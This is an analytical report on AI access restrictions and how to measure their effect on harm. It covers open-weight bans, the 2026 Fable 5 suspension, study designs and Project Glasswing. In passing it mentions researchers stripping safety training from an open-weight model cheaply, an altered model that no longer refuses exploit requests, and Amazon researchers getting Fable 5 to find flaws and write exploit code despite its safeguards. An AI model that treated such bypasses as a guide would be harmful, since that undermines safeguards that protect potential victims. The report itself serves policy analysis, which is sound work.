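A government that can't remove the copies could make it a crime to have one. The UK government proposed such an offence in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. As introduced, the bill made it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A study of this ban would need the offence's final wording and the date it took effect, because Parliament can amend a bill before passing it and an offence may take effect later than the Act that creates it.

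A general image model that someone could misuse to create such images was probably not "made or adapted" for that purpose, but a version trained specially on abuse images was. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to own the specially trained version, so banning it places little burden on other people.

Cyber-capable models are much harder to define in this way, because the same skills are used for attack and defence. Even an altered version of GLM-5.3 that no longer refuses requests for exploits could help a security tester, and OpenAI gives approved defenders something similar through Daybreak Red. A possession ban would either take the model from defenders or require a system for licensing them. Unlike a provider that offers vetted access, the licensing authority would have no record of what licence holders did with their copies.

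Such a ban is also hard to enforce, because the police would usually find a model only when searching a computer for some other reason. The people most likely to obey are those least likely to cause harm. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 100 of them intend to misuse it. After the ban, 90% of the harmless owners delete their copies, but only 10% of those who intend misuse do. The number of owners falls from 10,000 to 1,080, while the number who intend misuse falls from 100 to 90.

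A possession offence can still be useful because it lets prosecutors act before someone has used the tool and gives websites a strong reason to stop hosting it. These benefits are greater for image generators than for cyber tools. People can generate abuse images without anybody noticing, so possession of the tool may be the only thing the police can prove. A cyberattack is already a crime and usually has a victim who may report it.

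### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close enough to the leading American models that some US officials reportedly considered forbidding American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies signed a letter organised by Nvidia against restrictions on open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter came out, and that Anthropic didn't sign.

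Amodei replied to the resulting criticism in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, a danger he says doesn't depend on whether they publish the weights. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models.

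According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, Anthropic later offered lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

Supporters of restrictions argue mainly that publishing weights is irreversible. A government that restricts a harmless model by mistake can lift the restriction later, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous one. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that safety tests of the original model reveal little about versions modified by others. They cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open-weight model for under $200. Toh and Jain would keep small educational models freely available, allow open weights for some models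 of middling capability, and limit the most capable models to vetted organisations through controlled access.

Opponents argue that restrictions push people to use AI where nobody can supervise them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects excluded users to turn to unapproved tools and to providers outside Western regulation. Gomes also stresses the effect on poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and many others can't train advanced models of their own, so open-weight models are among their few ways to use AI without depending on a foreign company. Harry Godfrey, who represents a group of nearly 200 smaller technology companies, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

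Gomes would rather put controls on hardware, for example with chips that can verifiably report what kind of work they are doing. This makes sense when files are easy to copy, because chips are still scarce. But Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem, and such controls would not cover most chips already in use.

Both sides can accept that a release is irreversible and still disagree about how much one country can prevent. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading closed models, while Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. If the US government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo's weights, attackers could still have downloaded the better Chinese model, so the best open-weight model would still have been 93 days behind. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would affect attackers even less, because most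 attackers aren't American companies. The argument from irreversibility is strongest when a model is well ahead of every open-weight rival, or when the United States and China both adopt the same rule.

They also disagree about what mandatory testing would mean in practice. In a headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That is unfair if the test measures only how dangerous a model is, but reasonable if the test requires safeguards to survive modification, which Toh and Jain consider the right test for any open-weight release. Developers don't yet know how to make such safeguards reliable, so the requirement would amount to a ban on open-weight models with dangerous capabilities.

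Events in 2026 have tested some of the predictions. Several weeks before "Black October", Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because little had visibly changed after GLM-5.3's release. At the end of October he largely stood by this, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might not be the right word for such an expensive and disruptive period.

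GLM-5.3 is an imperfect substitute for the release Lambert imagined. By the time its weights came out, Mozilla and other Glasswing partners had already spent months on repairs with Mythos Preview. They would not have had those months if the release had come in April. If the damage from GLM-5.3 turns out to be small, the period of restricted access may be part of the reason.

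## Designs for measuring the effect on harm

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable to all their users on the same evening, and Fable 5 returned to the public less than three weeks later. A sudden change like this might show whether restricting a model reduces harm, but this gap was short and many other things changed during it. A provider could learn more by planning a restriction as an experiment.

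### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates. The company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

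Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

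The government's stated reason was espionage. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's first letter named military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had made Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive had refused the administration's demand to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5 (The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*).

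Anthropic disputed both that account and the danger. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. When the company later tested this, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

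More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, that Chinese models were only months behind, and that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the letter, added in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that no language model can resist every jailbreak. It also pointed out that many of the open-source programmers who rely on such tools aren't US citizens.

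If other models are nearly as good, neither attackers nor defenders lose much from a suspension, which creates some tension in the experts' argument. The experts can still be right that defenders lost more, because vetted defenders had Mythos 5, while attackers could get only Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic describes as the strongest it has ever applied.

Neither side offered a measurement of harm. The government's concern would be very hard to test with public data, because an intelligence agency that steals secrets tries to hide the theft.

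### What an event study could learn

An event study estimates an effect separately for each day or week around a sudden change. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) uses this method to study sudden changes in the supply of language models. It tracks the gap between unverified and verified reviews over the seven days before and after each change, excluding the day itself. The change in supply is a likely cause if the gap is steady beforehand and jumps just afterwards, but something else may be responsible if the gap was already growing.

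A study of the suspension could compare attacks that Fable 5 might have helped with, such as those that exploit newly discovered flaws, with attacks it could hardly affect, such as those using passwords stolen years ago. The suspension suits this comparison because users had no warning and couldn't prepare for it. The models also became available again, so an unrelated trend would have to change direction twice, on the right dates, to produce the same pattern.

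*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used both switches to study programmers. Claude's coding tool can record which model helped write a change, so Hua identified 297 GitHub users who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 Opus 4.8 users who never used Fable 5. Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week. It was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

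In Hua's data, people quickly found a substitute. Fable 5 accounted for 82% of the group's proposals before the suspension and under 1% during it, when about three-quarters named Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, its share rose only to 27%.

No published study appears to have measured whether the suspension changed the number of attacks or the damage they caused. Measuring this would be difficult for several reasons.

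The first problem is that the controls lasted only 18 days, while an attacker may need weeks to turn a flaw into a break-in and the victim may not notice for months. An attack prevented in June might therefore lower the number of incidents recorded in September. Because the models had been out for only three days, the suspension mainly kept people from starting to use Fable 5, and most of any "before" period would also be a time without it.

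Substitutes also make the effect on harm hard to measure. Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals stayed available, and The Next Web notes that GLM-5.2 launched on 13 June, the day after the order. A study that found no change in attacks wouldn't show whether Fable 5 had been harmless or attackers had used a substitute.

Other things changed in the same weeks. Anthropic extended Glasswing on 2 June, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Comparing June with July would therefore combine the effect of the model's return with that of the stricter filter.

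### Comparisons that a provider could arrange

A provider controls who gets access and when, so it can plan an unbiased comparison in advance. The simplest way is to admit approved applicants in random order. Suppose a provider has approved 400 organisations for a restricted cyber model but can only set up 100 a month. It draws lots for the order, then compares the organisations admitted in the first month with those still waiting. Everyone approved eventually gets access, and a lottery is arguably fairer than admitting the best-connected first.

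This design assumes that organisations on the waiting list behave as they would have without the programme. Some might delay their own security work until they get the model, which would make it look more useful than it is. The main threat, however, is that the design will underestimate the benefit. If an admitted organisation repairs widely used open-source software, those still waiting become safer too, and the two groups then look alike even though the programme has helped both. The comparison also ends when the last group joins, so it can only measure effects that appear within a few months.

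If a provider scores its applicants, it can compare those who narrowly passed with those who narrowly failed. Suppose it admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. Organisations that scored 69 and 70 are probably much alike, so a sharp difference in their later security would be an effect of access. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a score threshold fails if people can control which side they fall on. If the threshold is 70, applicants may learn how to gain the few points they need, or a reviewer may raise a 69 to a 70 for a firm he likes. Researchers can look for this by checking whether suspiciously many applicants scored exactly 70. They also need many applicants near the threshold. The result applies only to these borderline cases, but they are the people who would gain or lose access if the provider moved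 the threshold slightly.

Both of these designs measure what defenders gain from access and how often approved users misuse it. They provide little evidence about attackers, who rarely apply to a vetting programme and should rarely be approved. To study the wider public, a provider can introduce a restriction in different regions at different times and use the regions that don't yet have it as the comparison group, as in difference-in-differences.

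A staggered rollout relies on the assumption that the regions would have followed similar trends without the restriction. This is unlikely if the provider starts where misuse is growing fastest, so it should choose the order at random or base it on something unrelated to misuse, such as when translations are ready. Users can also spoil the comparison by connecting through a region that the restriction hasn't reached.

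Researchers can also misjudge the effect of a restriction by using regions that already have it as a comparison. Suppose identity checks start in region A in January and reduce its monthly misuse from 100 cases to 85 by March and 70 by April. Checks start in region B in April and reduce its misuse from 100 cases to 90 that month. Between March and April, misuse fell by 15 cases in A and 10 in B, so a direct comparison would suggest that the checks added 5 cases in B. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each region only with those that don't have the checks yet.

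The provider can isolate the effect of enforcement, as the Honolulu probation experiment did, by keeping its rule the same for everyone and randomly choosing which accounts get an extra check, such as a monthly human review.

The extra checks also detect more misuse, so the provider needs a separate audit, equally thorough for accounts with and without them, to measure the outcome. The biggest problem is that people with several accounts can move their misuse to one without the extra checks. Assigning linked accounts, such as those that share a payment card, to the same group reduces this problem but will miss people who hide the links.

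### Varying access and monitoring separately

The designs so far each change one thing, but a two-by-two design changes two things independently, so researchers can see how each works with and without the other. For example, a provider could randomly assign 4,000 approved users to four equal groups. Half the users would get a specialised cyber model and half a general one. Within each half, 1,000 users would have routine monitoring and 1,000 would have close monitoring.

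The invented results below give cases of misuse per 1,000 users, as found by an audit that treats all four groups alike.

| Model | Routine monitoring | Close monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 4 | 3 |
| Specialised model | 12 | 5 |

The effect of possession is the difference between the rows. The specialised model adds 8 cases under routine monitoring but only 2 under close monitoring. The effect of enforcement is the difference between the columns, a fall of 1 case with the general model and 7 with the specialised one.

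A trial that varied only the model, with routine monitoring throughout, would show that the specialised model tripled misuse, and the provider might then decide to withhold it from these users. But the full table shows that the specialised model with close monitoring produces 5 cases, just one more than the general model with routine monitoring, while giving these users a much better tool for defence.

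The design assumes that members of different groups don't share accounts or answers. If someone with the specialised model passes exploits to a colleague who has the general one, the effect of access will look too small. The main practical obstacle is the number of users needed. Finding out whether monitoring has a larger effect with one model than the other takes roughly four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size, because the estimate combines the chance variation of four small groups.

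One group gets the most dangerous model with the lightest monitoring, so for ethical reasons the trial should also include only people to whom the provider would willingly give that combination anyway. It therefore can't include the suspected attackers whose behaviour matters most.

The two-by-two design also does not measure the effect of prohibition, because all four groups have the same rule. A provider could test one part of this effect by sending a random half of its users a plain explanation of what the rule allows. If those users then did more defensive work than the other half, uncertainty about the rule must have been holding them back. Testing how a criminal law deters people would be much harder, because a government cannot realistically make an act illegal for a random half of its citizens.

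### Displacement in Buenos Aires

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if a restriction moves harm instead of preventing it. In July 1994, terrorists attacked a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, and the government then posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) used this change to measure the effect of police on car theft, because it wasn't a response to ordinary crime.

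The study covered 876 city blocks, 37 of which had a protected institution. Thefts on the protected blocks fell by about 75% relative to the comparison blocks, with no appreciable effect one or two blocks away. Di Tella and Schargrodsky acknowledged that they couldn't rule out displacement. If thieves had moved to the comparison blocks, those blocks would no longer show what would have happened without the police.

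Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, reanalysed the data without needing any unaffected blocks. They trained a statistical model on thefts before the police arrived, used it to forecast how many thefts each block would have had without the policy, and subtracted the forecast from the actual number. The table shows their estimates for August 1994. The last column multiplies the change per block by the number of blocks.

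| Blocks | Number | Change in thefts per block | Change in total thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a protected institution | 37 | −0.049 | −2 |
| One block away | 161 | −0.035 | −6 |
| Two blocks away | 226 | +0.064 | +14 |
| More than two blocks away | 452 | +0.041 | +19 |
| All blocks | 876 | +0.029 | +25 |

On these estimates, the police reduced theft on the blocks they guarded and on adjacent blocks, but the neighbourhoods as a whole had about 25 more thefts that month than they would have had otherwise. The pattern was the same in September. Data from the protected blocks alone would therefore have made the policy look successful.

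The total is much less certain than the table suggests. Thieves who gave up about 8 thefts near the police are unlikely to have committed 33 extra ones elsewhere. Celli and colleagues mention that the government may have taken police from other blocks to guard the institutions, which could explain some of the rise. Car theft may also have been increasing across the city for unrelated reasons. The forecasts use data only from April to mid-July, so they could easily miss such an increase, which would then be wrongly attributed to the policy.

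Comparing blocks with each other has its own weakness, because the result depends on which blocks are used. Celli and colleagues found that protected blocks had 0.055 fewer thefts per block in September than blocks more than two blocks away. They had only 0.008 fewer than adjacent blocks, probably because the police also deterred thieves on the adjacent blocks. A researcher has to assume either that some places were unaffected or that the past is a good guide to what would have happened without the police protection.

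As with the protected blocks, an AI provider's records may show misuse falling after a restriction while the users it turned away move to other models and resellers. This displacement can also bias a randomised trial. Suppose a provider has 200 cases of misuse, split evenly between two halves of its accounts, and adds checks to one half. If 40 cases move from the checked accounts to the unchecked ones, the checked half will have 60 cases and the other half 140. The checks will appear to reduce misuse by 57%, although the total is still 200.

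To detect whether offenders move from checked to unchecked accounts, a provider can randomise in two stages, a design that Celli and colleagues credit to Hudgens and Halloran. The provider first chooses at random which regions will have checks on many accounts and which on few, then randomly chooses the accounts to check within each region. If unchecked accounts show more misuse in regions with many checks than in regions with few, offenders are moving between accounts. This design can't detect moves to another company's model, so researchers also need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on which model the attacker used.

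### How many incidents a study needs

Serious harms are rare, and counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. If the expected number of incidents is 46, the actual number will usually be between 39 and 53. Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To detect a restriction that halves the number of incidents, such a study needs roughly 46 expected incidents without the restriction and 23 with it. The difference of 23 is then about 2.8 times its standard error of about 8.3, which is the ratio required for this power and false-alarm risk.

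Smaller effects require far more incidents:

| Real reduction | Expected incidents without the restriction | Expected incidents with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 20% | 350 | 280 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 |
| 5% | 6,100 | 5,800 |

These figures assume that the two groups or periods are equally large and that incidents occur independently, but attacks often come in campaigns. If every campaign hit five victims, a study would need 46 campaigns, or 230 incidents, to detect a halving.

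By this standard, an event study of the June suspension could have detected a halving of attacks that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 only if about 46 such attacks would otherwise have occurred in the 18 days, or roughly 2.5 a day. Researchers who can't tell which model an attacker used have to count all attacks. If one attack in ten used the suspended models and the suspension stopped half of those, total attacks would fall by only 5%, and the study would need about 6,100 attacks in each period to detect the change.

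The two-by-two example has too few cases as well. With 1,000 users in each group, the difference between 12 cases and 5 could easily arise by chance. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,600 users in each of those two groups.

Catastrophes can't be studied this way. If an AI-assisted catastrophe would happen once every 50 years on average without a restriction, researchers would have to wait 2,300 years for 46 of them, and they would also need a comparable world with the restriction. A year without a catastrophe after a restriction starts is almost no evidence that it works, because the chance of such a year would be about 98% with no restriction and 99% with one that halved the risk.

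### Intermediate outcomes

Researchers can get more data by measuring precursors to harm, such as the number of working exploits or how many days a flaw stays unfixed. But a change in these measures shows a change in harm only if the two are closely connected.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the closest study so far to a test of how vetted access affects harm. It compares software flaws at 13 large US organisations in Project Glasswing with those at Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. It uses public databases that record when each flaw became known, whose software it affected and whether attackers are known to have used it.

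After Glasswing began, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms. They took no longer than before to fix the flaws that people reported to them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. Most of this fall was in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public.

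Mosk also found that the number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the fall in the share exploited doesn't by itself show a large reduction in harm. The share can fall just because the total number of flaws has grown. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If defenders then find another 1,500 that no attacker knows about, the share falls to 0.56%, although attackers are still exploiting the same 14.

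The extra repairs may still have been worthwhile, because attackers might have found some of those flaws later, especially once they had better models. A study published in November 2026 would be too early to measure that benefit. The number of flaws exploited didn't rise, which is some evidence against the worry that announcing so many would help attackers. But the results don't show that Glasswing reduced that number.

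The study compares firms with and without access to Mythos Preview, so it estimates what defenders gained from having the model. Attackers had no authorised access whichever firm's software they attacked, so the comparison can't estimate the benefit of keeping the model from them, which is the reason for restricting it. Anthropic also chose which firms got access, and the excluded firms follow different disclosure rules, so the two groups might have diverged even if no firm had received the model.

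Mosk found displacement too. Independent researchers who had searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. More of them were also credited with finding flaws in Chinese products. The comparison firms therefore probably got extra help because of Glasswing, which would make the programme's effect on disclosures look smaller than it was.

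A count of repairs also doesn't measure whether users installed them, as Mosk acknowledges. Researchers could partly measure installation by scanning the internet for systems that still run the faulty version. These scans don't depend on a provider's records, and they cover organisations outside the programme. They miss computers that aren't directly reachable from the internet, including most laptops.

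Researchers can set up decoy computers that record every attempt to break in. The count doesn't rise just because a provider improves its monitoring, and it includes attackers who have moved to another model. But decoys mostly attract automated attacks on random targets. They would probably miss a skilled team targeting a particular hospital or bank, and such a team may recognise a decoy and avoid it.

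An outcome measure can also be too insensitive to show an effect. In a sample of the code changes that Hua studied, the programmers themselves had accepted 95% of those merged, and over 90% of proposals were already succeeding before Fable 5 came out. A better model had little room to improve this measure, so the small effect doesn't show that Fable 5 was no more useful than Opus 4.8. A study of harm could have the same problem if it counted attacks that nearly always fail, with or without AI, because their targets are well defended.

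Researchers can test whether an intermediate outcome, such as the time taken to repair software flaws, predicts harm if the harm is frequent enough to count. If regions that repair flaws faster go on to have fewer ransomware payments, repair time is a reasonable stand-in for that kind of harm. Researchers should repeat the test as attackers change their methods, because a fall in repair time from ten days to five would be much less valuable if attackers started to use flaws within hours of discovery. No such test is possible for catastrophes, so anyone who uses an intermediate outcome to argue that a restriction prevents them has to defend the connection by reasoning about how a catastrophe would happen.

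## What a restriction costs and who bears it

A restriction that prevents harm also takes a useful tool from people who meant no harm. Even with a good estimate of the harm prevented, decision-makers have to weigh it against that loss to judge whether the restriction is worthwhile, and they are often not the people who lose the tool.

### The tradeoff between misuse and use

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a framework for this judgement that divides misuse into three stages, called the Misuse Chain. Someone first obtains the capabilities they need, then the misuse causes harm, and then other people respond. In the first stage, for example, someone who wants to make a poison designed by an AI model also needs ingredients and equipment.

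Society can intervene at any stage of misuse by limiting access to the model or the ingredients, reducing the harm (as an email filter does when it catches a fraudulent message), or punishing the offender. Access restrictions belong to the first stage. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later stages because more facts are available by then. A prosecutor knows what someone did with a model's answer, whereas a provider has to judge from the request. Early restrictions therefore tend to block more legitimate use, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

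Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting a capability is warranted when measures at the other stages aren't enough, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. The journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), says that restrictions are warranted "in some circumstances" when these conditions hold, which suggests that meeting all three may not always be enough. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell), a summary for general readers, says that the case is strongest when "some or all" of the conditions hold. Under this looser wording, a severe enough harm could justify even a blunt restriction.

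Two of Anderljung and Hazell's examples show how the conditions work. It is hard to protect people from a chemical weapon once someone has one, so they favour limits on models that can design poisons, although they expect checks on orders for chemicals to matter more. For phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective measures may be at the receiving end, because a model can hardly tell a request for one from a request for a marketing email, and recipients can use better filters.

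They also express the tradeoff as a product of two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. (One sentence in the preprint defines the targetedness ratio the other way up, but the equation and the later discussion use it as above.)

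### Two restrictions with opposite aim

Suppose a model has 10,000 legitimate users and 100 attackers, and each legitimate user gains $1,000 a year from it. Restriction A stops 80% of the legitimate users and 30% of the attackers. Restriction B stops 30% of the legitimate users and 80% of the attackers. The table gives the harm prevented minus the benefit lost each year.

| Harm per attacker | Restriction A | Restriction B |
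|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | −$7.4 million | −$1.4 million |
| $100,000 | −$5 million | +$5 million |
| $1 million | +$22 million | +$77 million |

B is always better than A, but it can still be worse than no restriction. If each attacker causes $20,000 of harm, B prevents $1.6 million in harm but costs legitimate users $3 million. If each causes $1 million, even A does more good than harm, and a government with no better option should choose it over doing nothing.

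Restriction A blocks 8,030 people in every row and restriction B blocks 3,080, so these totals can't determine whether a restriction is worthwhile. A breaks even when an attacker causes about 267 times as much harm as a legitimate user gains, and B breaks even at 37.5 times.

These calculations assume that the attackers a restriction stops are typical. Suppose 100 attackers cause $100,000 of harm each on average, but 20 skilled ones cause $460,000 each and the other 80 cause $10,000 each. If B stops only the 80 unskilled attackers, it prevents $800,000 of harm instead of $8 million, and its net benefit of $5 million becomes a net loss of $2.2 million. This is a realistic worry because skilled attackers are probably the hardest to exclude.

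The availability of substitutes does not always change whether a restriction does more good than harm. If everyone who loses the model switches to another that is 90% as useful to them, the harm prevented and the benefit lost both fall to a tenth of what they would be with no substitute, so their ratio stays the same. But the net gain may then be too small to cover the cost of running the restriction. The balance can also change if one side has better substitutes than the other, for instance if attackers use an open-weight model that a bank's rules forbid its security staff to use.

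The benefit of a use also includes what it does for other people. A programmer who repairs a flaw in a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update, so losing one such user could cost far more than $1,000.

### What defenders gained from restricted models

The most detailed account from a defender is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, which reports that the company fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The table shows where the 423 flaws came from. The figures for the three middle categories are approximate because Mozilla described their split only as "roughly in third".

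| How Mozilla learned of the flaw | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as feeding the browser random input | about 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Mozilla usually doesn't test whether an attacker could exploit such a flaw, and most attacks on Firefox need to combine several flaws. The repairs therefore prevented fewer than 180 attacks, perhaps far fewer, unless attackers would have used some of the flaws many times.

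Mozilla fixed 22 flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, and 271 found with the restricted Mythos Preview. The increase overstates the restricted model's advantage, because Mozilla also built a much better system for directing models and testing their findings. It developed this system with Opus 4.6 and found many serious flaws that way before it had Mythos Preview. Mozilla saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Isolating the restricted model's contribution would require running both models through the same system on the same code, and Mozilla has reported no such test.

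Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

Repairs have been much slower, at least in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May, it had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and they had repaired 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs. The proportion repaired had doubled to 12%, but the number of disclosed flaws still unrepaired had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

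Even the number of repairs is in dispute. VulnCheck, a security company, found in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public list marked only 217 flaws as fixed, though the list may be out of date. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two of them. This could mean that the repairs came in time or that attackers had little interest in these flaws.

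The programme also makes work for people outside it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic said in October that it didn't have enough people to check its findings, and it now lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Maintainers can decline, but those who accept do checking that Anthropic would otherwise have to do.

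Like Mosk's study, these figures cover only what some defenders gained from having the model. Judging the restriction would also require an estimate of what the excluded defenders would have found with the same model, and nobody has published one. Thousands of companies could have searched their own private code, which no Glasswing partner could see.

Wider access might still have added few repairs in open-source software, because finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty. Anthropic wrote in May that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. Companies with their own engineers would probably have repaired more. A public release would also have given attackers the model, so even many extra repairs wouldn't prove that releasing it would have been better.

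### Who goes without

Anthropic chose its partners partly by how many people depend on them. When it extended Glasswing in June to sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, it estimated that an attack on any one new partner could affect more than 100 million people (The Decoder, *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*). This is sensible when places are limited, but it excludes almost every small hospital and local water company. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), which organisations with little money for security are the least likely to meet.

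Small organisations still benefit when a partner repairs software they use. A village clinic that runs Firefox gets the same update as a large bank, but it gets no fix for a flaw in a booking system that only a few clinics use, because nobody with access has a reason to look there. Exclusion therefore harms small organisations most when they rely on unusual software.

Access alone might not help organisations with fewer resources much, because they may lack the staff to make repairs. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that critical infrastructure is very hard to patch, and she doubts how much these organisations will benefit. Money for repairs may help them more than a place in the programme.

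When a restriction excludes people by country, whether it appears worthwhile can depend on whose losses are counted. The June expansion left most countries without a partner, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating its terms. In the earlier example, suppose that 2,000 of the 3,000 legitimate users whom restriction B blocks live abroad, and that all the attackers' victims live at home. If each attacker would do $20,000 of harm, an official who counts only domestic losses would approve the restriction, because it prevents $1.6 million of harm for $1 million of lost benefit. Including foreign users raises the lost benefit to $3 million, for a net loss of $1.4 million. The official may have a duty to put citizens first, but the foreign users bear most of the cost and have no say in the decision.

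The formula also leaves out the power that a restriction gives to whoever controls access. Glasswing's partners include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so the restriction may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic sells a product that finds and repairs flaws, and The Decoder notes that the company is in effect selling protection against attacks with models like its own. These commercial interests mean that outsiders need to check Anthropic's account of the danger, though they do not show that the company acted in bad faith.

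Outsiders have found it difficult to check the results of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The partners' agreements initially kept their findings confidential, although Anthropic later allowed them to share these, including with the press. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes the company as saying that partners had asked for the confidentiality. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld the details behind its results and expected people to trust it.

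Ji asks whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and decide whom to invite. A government would have more democratic authority, but the US government kept its own testing framework secret, so a government's decisions wouldn't necessarily be easier to check.

### Restricting before there is proof

Requiring proof of benefit before imposing a restriction would rule out nearly every measure against catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare to study and the data would come only after one had happened. Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, which is another reason for caution.

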